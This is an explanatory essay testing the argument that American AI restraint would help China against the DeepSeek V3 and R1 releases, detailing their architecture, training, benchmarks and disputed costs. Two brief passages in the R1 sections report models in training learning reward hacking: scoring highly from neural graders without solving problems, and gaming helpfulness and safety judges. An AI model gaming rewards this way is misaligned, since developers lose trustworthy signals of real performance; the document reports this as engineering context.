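# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a Test of the Argument That American AI Restraint Helps China

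## The argument against American restraint and the DeepSeek releases

The China argument against restraint is that China will gain the advantage if the United States slows or restricts its development of artificial intelligence. Restraint here means any deliberate limit on building or releasing AI, from a required safety test to a full pause. Race advocates, who want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, use the argument against both modest regulation and outright moratoriums. Restraint advocates, who want to slow, limit or coordinate that development, have to answer it. In December 2024 and January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released two language models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models at a low stated training cost, and people on both sides cited the releases as proof that they were right.

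The argument is older than DeepSeek. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2023, quoted several current or former chief executives who wanted to move fast to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that Washington policy circles had by then adopted ideas that made the race look urgent: human-level AI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

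People also kept making the argument against American restraint after the DeepSeek releases. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety. Within days Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026) relayed his remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Leavy (2026) made the same charge in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

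### Training, compute and the frontier

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, they run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words (Fortune, 2026).

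Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards good answers, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025) describes how this can produce a "reasoning" model. The developer gives a pretrained model hard problems in mathematics, science or programming, lets it write out long intermediate working before it answers, and rewards correct solutions. With enough room to work, the model begins to catch and correct its own mistakes, although nobody programmed it to. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

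Developers train AI models on specialised chips, mainly graphics processors designed by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the amount of computing power a developer uses, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). The final training run is the one that produces the finished model, so its cost excludes research, failed attempts, staff and the purchase of the chips. Compute efficiency is how capable a model a developer can train with a given amount of compute. Claims of unusually cheap training matter because China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and higher efficiency could make up for the missing hardware.

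The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. China's lag is the number of months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model of equal measured ability. A developer can keep its lag short by fast following, which means using what the leader has shown to work to reach the same level soon afterwards. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes the weights so anyone can download, run and modify the models.

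### DeepSeek and its models

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, announced a laboratory for general-purpose AI in April 2023 and spun it off that July as a separate company, DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou. (Ball dates the founding to May.) Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had co-founded High-Flyer, founded and leads DeepSeek. High-Flyer gave the company money and hardware when venture investors hesitated. Liang had begun buying Nvidia chips in quantity by 2021 and reportedly held 10,000 of one advanced type before the United States restricted their sale to China. Ball adds that a trading firm's experience with large computing systems carries over well to training models.

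DeepSeek had been releasing models since November 2023, and researchers respected its papers well before the wider public heard of the company. V3's weights appeared online without documentation on 25 December 2024 (Willison 2024, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*), and the announcement and technical paper followed the next day. DeepSeek (2024) reported that it pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It gave the model's size as 671 billion parameters, with only 37 billion active at a time, a design called mixture of experts that saves compute. The stated training cost of about $5.5 million drew attention at once.

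DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. It had put out a preview on 20 November 2024. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3, and DeepSeek (2025) claimed that it performed on a par with o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The company released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and told other developers they could distil from it. It also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. By Ball's figures, R1 cost 27 times less to use than o1.

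The financial markets reacted a week later. By 26 January DeepSeek's app ranked first in downloads in Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17%. That erased almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom fell more than 19% and the American shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, fell more than 15%. Prices partly recovered within the week (Froman, 2025, *DeepSeek*). The sell-off is evidence about investors' expectations of chip demand, not a good measure of the gap between the two countries in AI. A cheaper way to train models would have threatened Nvidia's sales forecasts even if a Californian company had found it.

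According to DeepSeek's list of releases, the company updated both models in the spring of 2025, then released V3.1 on 21 August, V3.2 on 1 December and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. The early outside evidence that Franzen (2026) had seen for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* pointed to better performance for the price, but no clear lead in ability.

### Five premises

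For the China argument to go through, several separate things have to be true:

1. Chinese developers are close enough behind to pass a United States that slows down.
2. Chinese progress would continue if American progress slowed.
3. The restraint on offer would slow American laboratories by a meaningful amount.
4. A lead of months matters.
5. China would not restrain itself in turn.

Closeness is the easiest of these to quantify. Amodei wants a slowdown, but in a passage quoted at the start of Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Let the American lead be L months, and let the United States give up S months of progress. If China loses no progress, the lead shrinks to L − S, and China passes the United States once S is larger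 than L. Estimates of L vary considerably. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 puts the model about three to six months behind the best American systems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years, but it gets there by converting a tenfold American advantage in compute into time, without measuring any models.

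The subtraction assumes that Chinese laboratories would advance at the same speed without new American models to follow. ChinaTalk doubts this, and compares the laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil from American models, adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and pick up ideas from published work, gossip and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if it could not follow in this way. If Chinese developers lose a fraction f of each month that the United States gives up, a slowdown of S months changes an American lead of L months to L − S(1 − f). With a lead of seven months and a slowdown of twelve, China would be five months ahead if f is zero, but the United States would be one month ahead if f is one half.

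Nobody has observed f, and the estimate of 13 to 14 months is for a hypothetical case, so it is less reliable than a comparison of two released models. Still, the formula shows a tension in the argument. If Chinese laboratories stay close because they follow, a short lag is not evidence that they could keep up the pace without a leader. A race advocate who cites the short lag therefore has to show that imitation does not explain it.

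How much restraint would set back American developers depends on the kind of restraint. Astral Codex Ten considers bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which ask the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, protect whistleblowers and report what they find. The essay estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a next-generation training run at $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told Astral Codex Ten that staff time and delay would bring the figure nearer 1%, and the essay allows another 1% for the demands likely to come next. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. The essay holds that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each equal multiple of compute gains an equal amount of time, the loss comes to between three and six days.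 The inputs are informal guesses, and the essay concedes that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would still put the delay at a month or two.

Restraint advocates have since asked for more than this. ChinaTalk considers limits on the compute that companies may use, or on their use of AI to automate AI research. It also considers requiring laboratories to hold back finished models for longer safety tests. By the same conversion, halving American compute would set American laboratories back roughly four to seven months, and the upper end of that range would erase a lead of six to seven months if Chinese laboratories lost no time. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to take away a chunk of the lead but not all of it. Delaying releases might instead widen the true gap, since American laboratories would keep advancing in private while Chinese ones had less to copy. The China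 argument is therefore weak against disclosure rules but has real force against a long unilateral cut in compute.

The two camps disagree about whether a lead of a few months matters because they disagree about what the race is for. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that even very short-lived differences in ability can have long-term consequences for the country that falls behind. People who hold this view usually think a sufficiently advanced system would speed up its own improvement, or deliver a military advantage that the other side could never undo. An essay in the law and national security publication Lawfare replies that the contest has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings minimal rewards, because the only lasting way to win would be to disable or subjugate the other country. A few months' lead would bring some sales and prestige if AI improves smoothly, but could be worth nearly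 everything if there is a threshold past which the leader can't be caught. In Astral Codex Ten's reading, the Chinese government does not believe in such a threshold and has accepted a gap in models while it concentrates on using AI in factories, robots and weapons.

The last premise concerns China's intentions, and the evidence on it is mostly statements. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had voiced unease about the speed of AI. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports the remark, but it also reports that Gao would restrict systems able to rewrite their own goals, that another panellist wanted mandatory reporting of incidents, and that Beijing is speeding up work on a general AI law.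 Restraint advocates seldom ask the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes two prominent advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, who both want a pause that China joins. Krueger thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down than the United States has. If China did agree and both sides could check compliance, the size of the lag would hardly matter.

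### What one case can test

American laboratories were working at full speed when DeepSeek released V3 and R1 in the winter of 2024–25. The releases therefore show what DeepSeek achieved without an American slowdown, and offer only indirect evidence of what it would have achieved with one.

The releases bear most directly on how close Chinese models are to American ones, since anyone could run R1 and o1 on the same tests. The useful evidence on whether Chinese progress would continue on its own is which chips DeepSeek used, which published methods it built on, and whether it trained on the outputs of American models. The episode provides almost no evidence about how much safety rules would slow American developers, because no such rule was holding them back. It also provides little evidence about the value of a lead of a few months. Ball judged that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for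 truly dangerous uses, and near-parity between two such models does not show how much a short lead would matter with stronger ones.

Inferring China's intentions from the releases is even harder, because nobody had offered China a mutual limit to refuse and DeepSeek is a private company. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* suggests that the Chinese government probably orchestrated R1 and three other Chinese launches around the Lunar New Year, but it gives no evidence beyond their timing.

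There is also a selection problem, because people discuss DeepSeek for its surprising result, and the timing favoured a follower. Reasoning models were new, and on Ball's account the early stage of the method did not need massive compute, so a capable team with a modest number of chips could catch up faster than it might have a year earlier or later. However, the other three launches also came with claims to match o1, so R1 may not have been a fluke of one company. Some basic facts were also disputed from the start. Rush Doshi, a specialist whom Froman consulted, described one school that credited the result to a covert supply of advanced chips and another that credited technical innovation. The same model scores fit both explanations.

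The closest thing to an American slowdown came much later and was small. Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model was extremely good at hacking. Free Press Journal reports that Amodei and Altman have both said their companies slowed internal development, and that Altman said this put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so Chinese laboratories still had a new American system to follow.

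## What DeepSeek's own papers report

Most public knowledge of how DeepSeek built V3 and R1 comes from the company itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3. Two papers by the same team describe R1. One is an online paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek later revised. The other is a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, September 2025). Anyone who cites DeepSeek's efficiency to argue for racing or for restraint is relying on these papers, so it matters which of their claims rest on DeepSeek's word alone.

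### How V3 saves compute and memory

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has 61 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. The feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights, then processes each token separately. DeepSeek designed both parts to use fewer computing resources.

Mixture of experts changes the feed-forward part of the model. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. In all but V3's first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router scores the other 256 and picks eight for each token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, and the compute used per token depends on the active parameters.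 Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B uses about eleven times as many parameters per token, but V3's base model scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

The experts are on different chips, so if the router keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable offset, which the router adds to that expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the offsets of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises those of underused ones. The offset affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 228.7 billion parameters. The offset method scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics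 problems (74.5 against 70.7), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.2 against 68.3).

Multi-head latent attention saves memory. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. This store grows with the length of the text. An ordinary design with V3's dimensions would hold 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 attention heads, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value). DeepSeek compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model rebuilds the keys and values when needed, and adds 64 more that record position. The total of 576 is about one fifty-seventh of the ordinary store. The saving comes mostly when the model generates text, so it was also useful for R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write enormous numbers of long answers.

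Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so it learns more from each position in the training text. Adding it to a 228.7-billion-parameter model raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7, but lowered the MMLU score from 67.5 to 66.6. After training, a developer can drop the extra module that makes the second prediction or keep it to guess one token ahead. V3 accepts 85% to 90% of those guesses, so it generates text 1.8 times as fast.

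The last of the main savings came from lower-precision arithmetic. Developers usually train with 16 bits per number, but DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8, which in theory doubles their speed and also reduces memory use. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can force coarse rounding of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals that pass between layers. It also found that the Nvidia chip it used, the H800, keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals into 32-bit registers after every 128 additions. It kept the most sensitive steps, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit versions' training loss,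 a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions'.

### Working around the H800's slow links

To comply with American export rules, Nvidia gave the H800, its chip for the Chinese market, slower links between chips than the H100 has. Slow links are a serious handicap for a model of this size, which cannot fit on one chip. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s in groups of eight, called nodes. The engineers worked with 160 gigabytes a second of bandwidth between chips in the same node and 50 between nodes.

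Mixture of experts makes the communication problem worse. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 selectable experts over 64 chips in eight nodes, so a token's data had to travel to its chosen experts and back in nearly every layer. The company estimated that communication would take about as long as computation.

The engineers addressed this in several ways. They limited each token to experts in at most four nodes. The token's data crosses the slow connection once per node, and the faster links inside the node then pass it to the right chips. Because the fast links carry 3.2 times as much as the slow ones, each node can serve an average of 3.2 experts per token without taking longer. Four nodes could thus serve up to 13 experts, and V3 needs only eight. The engineers also reduced the traffic by converting the outgoing data to 8 bits.

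They then used a scheduling method they called DualPipe to keep the chips computing during most of the remaining delay. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the weights. DualPipe feeds batches of text into the chain of chips from both ends and pairs a forward step of one batch with a backward step of another, so that a chip computes for one while data for the other is in transit. The engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication and programmed them with low-level instructions.

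This left about 15% of each chip's processing units unavailable for the arithmetic of training, and in the same report DeepSeek asks chip makers to build separate hardware to manage communication between chips. The engineering was very skillful and recovered much of the performance that the slower links would have wasted. But a developer with faster links would have had less need for it, so it is not evidence that the restricted chips put DeepSeek at no disadvantage.

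### The $5.576 million sum

DeepSeek's famous cost figure for V3, $5,576,000, is 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek reports that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 of those hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. Extending the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took another 119,000 hours. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

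The hours fit the size of the cluster. If 2,048 chips share 2,664,000 hours, each runs for about 1,301 hours, or 54 days, which matches DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. The two later stages bring the total to about 57 days. This agreement shows that DeepSeek added up its own figures correctly, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rate per trillion tokens is 3.7 days of the same cluster's time expressed in chip-hours.

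The report states that the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The $2 is a rental price, although DeepSeek trained on its own cluster.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives some idea of how large the missing research was, because it includes results from a few of the trial runs. To test multi-token prediction and the new routing method, DeepSeek trained four small models on 1.33 trillion tokens each, two larger ones on 540 billion each and two more on 578 billion each. Multiplying the number of tokens by the parameters active for each token gives a rough measure of training compute, and by that measure these eight runs took about 11% as much compute as V3's pretraining. This estimate excludes the trials of 8-bit arithmetic and all the experiments that DeepSeek did not publish.

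V3's headline cost also leaves out the internal R1 model that DeepSeek used to produce part of V3's post-training data. That model wrote long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and the 5,000 GPU hours reported for post-training are far too few to include the making of it. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the older V2.5 on data made this way, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, while its answers became about twice as long. V3's strength in mathematics thus came partly from this reasoning research. Judging whether V3's cost was low by American standards would require counting American runs in the same way.

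### R1-Zero

R1 began as an experiment in reinforcement learning. Developers normally fine-tune a pretrained model on worked examples written or checked by people before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step and trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's pretrained base, using only problems with checkable answers.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To measure accuracy on a mathematics problem, software compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The format component required the model to write its working in a marked section before its answer. Neither component specified how the model should reason. DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network grade the reasoning, because it had seen models in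 training learn to get high scores from such graders without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking.

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published earlier. For each question q the model writes a group of G answers, 16 in this case. Each answer oᵢ earns a reward rᵢ, and the software converts the reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

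Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and leaving aside the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

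The software then adjusts the weights θ to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β·KL ) ]

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of giving answer oᵢ, divided by its probability before the update. Raising J makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The clip function limits how much a single update can raise J by changing an answer's probability. The KL term, with weight β = 0.001, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. In the first stage of training R1 itself, DeepSeek set ε at 10, so the limit applies only when an answer becomes more than eleven times as likely.

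The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. This is hard for a long chain of reasoning, since the model may reverse itself halfway through. GRPO uses the group average instead of a second network, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek tested both methods on a 16-billion-parameter model. GRPO did considerably better than PPO at PPO's default settings, but careful tuning of PPO almost closed the gap. GRPO's advantage is mainly that it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

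R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers grew steadily longer. The reward did not depend on length, but answers in which the model checks its steps and tries another approach tend to be right more often, so training made them more common. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training.

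DeepSeek presents this behaviour as having emerged without being taught, and both papers print a passage in which the model breaks off a calculation and starts again. Pure reinforcement learning did work, but it started from a strong base model, and engineers adjusted the limits during training. The pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. The model's use of the word "wait" rose most sharply at about the same time, after step 8,000.

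### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at problems and poor as a product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it had no training in tasks without a checkable answer. DeepSeek turned its method into a usable model in four stages:

1. It collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, and human annotators and language models rewrote them in a natural, conversational style. It then fine-tuned V3's base model on them. The AIME score of this version was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
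2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with an added reward for staying in one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.
3. It had this model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks. It fine-tuned the base model on the mixture.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. In the last 400 it added rewards from models that it had trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It stopped there because longer training against those judges led to reward hacking.

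The main gain from the last stage was in following instructions and pleasing users. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers to open-ended requests, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Making the output more readable lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 75.8% for R1-Zero to 71.5% for the finished R1. DeepSeek also warns against reading too much into R1's habit of thinking aloud as "I", which it says mostly reflects its own engineering. It chose the style because users liked it.

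*DeepSeek-R1* compares the finished model with V3 and American systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading general models in 2024. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
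| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 32.9 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 717 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
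| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed it in factual knowledge, graduate science and code editing. On repairing real software, both scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model of their kind. DeepSeek says it had not yet applied much reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tests take a long time to run.

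DeepSeek did not run o1 itself because access from mainland China was difficult. It copied o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports, so small differences between R1 and o1 may reflect different test conditions. Test questions may also have been in the training data, since V3's pretraining text runs up to July 2024, months after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, but it concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases. LiveCodeBench is less exposed to this risk because DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 onwards. R1 scored slightly above o1 there.

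The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* also itemises the cost of this work, which the Nature article leaves to its supplement. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours, and producing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. That figure covers turning an existing base model, V3, into R1. It excludes V3's pretraining, which took 18 times as many chip-hours, and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

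### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek's claims about the models' size and design are the easiest to confirm. Because the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters and see how many experts the router picks. Other companies have also run the models on hardware DeepSeek does not control. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese companies Huawei and SiliconFlow ran R1 on a system of 384 Huawei chips. It reports accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. This shows that the public weights perform like the model DeepSeek sells, but not whether that model matches o1.

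Zuo and colleagues also describe Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, activates 39 billion of them per token, and routes each token to eight of 256 experts. Its similarity to V3 suggests that other large developers can build on this design, but it does not confirm what DeepSeek's training cost.

Measured ability is nearly as easy to check. The academic paper *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, for example, tested the official V3 and R1 on questions from the American medical licensing examination, using their web pages and no further training. Four days after its release, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That ranking corrects for length and formatting, but the votes measure what people prefer and can miss errors that voters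 don't notice.

Another team needs to replicate R1's training recipe. DeepSeek published most of what that team would need: the reward rules, the GRPO formula, the number of steps and answers per question, and samples of its data, though not the full data set. DeepSeek itself repeated the R1-Zero procedure on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. This shows that the method does not depend on V3, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The smaller R1 models that DeepSeek distilled are not replications, because they were trained on R1's answers, without reinforcement learning.

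A successful replication would confirm that rewarding correct answers can produce long and accurate reasoning. It would not confirm how much DeepSeek spent, because the second team would already know that the method works and could skip most of the failed attempts. DeepSeek had a smaller version of the same advantage, since o1 had already shown that such a model was possible.

Peer review adds less certainty here than for a laboratory experiment that others can rerun. Reviewers can ask for clarification and missing details, but repeating the pretraining would take more than 2.5 million chip-hours.

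Outsiders cannot check some of DeepSeek's claims at all. The weights don't show how many tokens DeepSeek trained on, how many chips it ran and for how long, or how many earlier attempts it discarded. A specialist can judge whether 2.8 million chip-hours is plausible for a model of this design, but somewhat higher or lower figures would also be plausible. The number of discarded runs is even harder to estimate because nothing in the finished model constrains it.

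DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add machine-written text. It acknowledges that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Only someone with access to the data could count those answers, which is one reason the dispute over distillation has been so hard to settle.

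## Whether DeepSeek trained more cheaply than American laboratories

In January 2025 many people compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with American figures of $100 million or more and concluded that a Chinese company had done the same work for about a twentieth of the price. The American figures came from brief public remarks. When someone at an MIT event asked Altman whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more. Amodei had said that training a model cost about $100 million and that some models then in training would cost nearer $1 billion. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that neither man explained what he was counting. The comparison was therefore unreliable, since DeepSeek's figure covered only one training run at an assumed rental price.

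### The run, the chips and the company

The cost of the final training run is only part of what a developer spends. The developer also buys chips, often over several years and for use on many models, and spends money on salaries, data, electricity and experiments. A company could truthfully report a $6 million run while owning $1 billion of hardware and spending hundreds of millions a year.

Final runs are a small part of research compute spending at other companies too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million budget on final runs, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million. At those shares,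 V3's $5.6 million would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research compute. That is probably too low for DeepSeek's whole budget, because the shares count every model a company released in about a year and DeepSeek released several.

One might expect a follower to spend less on experiments, since the leader has already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

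### The reported 50,000 chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later and weaker chip for the Chinese market. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with orders for many more H20s. High-Flyer also had 10,000 older A100s, which were not part of this total. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

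The estimate that DeepSeek has access to 50,000 chips includes hardware it shares with High-Flyer, which uses some of it for trading, and the machines are in several places. Most of the chips are H20s, some of which were still on order. Several people, including Amodei, misreported the figure as 50,000 H100s, which would be a much more powerful fleet. Amodei later corrected himself and added that nobody could be certain the report was true.

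DeepSeek has not published a count of its chips. Its papers mention only the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, the 512 used for R1 and some A100s for preparatory work. But Patel and colleagues note that its job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs, which fits a large fleet better than a cluster of 2,048. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. Nvidia described DeepSeek's advances as "fully export control compliant". That doesn't settle the size of the fleet, but it is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China.

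If the estimate of 50,000 chips is roughly right, V3's cluster was about 4% of the fleet, and its 2.8 million chip-hours were less than 1% of what the fleet could supply in a year. Amodei valued the Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, roughly seven times the rental figure for the run.

Amodei goes too far in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* when he concludes from DeepSeek's chip fleet that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. If the $1.6 billion for servers and the $944 million for running them cover four years, the annual cost is about $640 million, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI spent on research compute alone in 2024. DeepSeek was well funded by ordinary standards, but it had much less money than the leading American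 laboratories.

### Whether the chip-hours are believable

Outsiders cannot see DeepSeek's logs, but they can work out how much compute a model of V3's design should need. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, did this with standard formulas. For a transformer, the number of operations F is approximately

F ≈ D · L · (6nd + 36d²)

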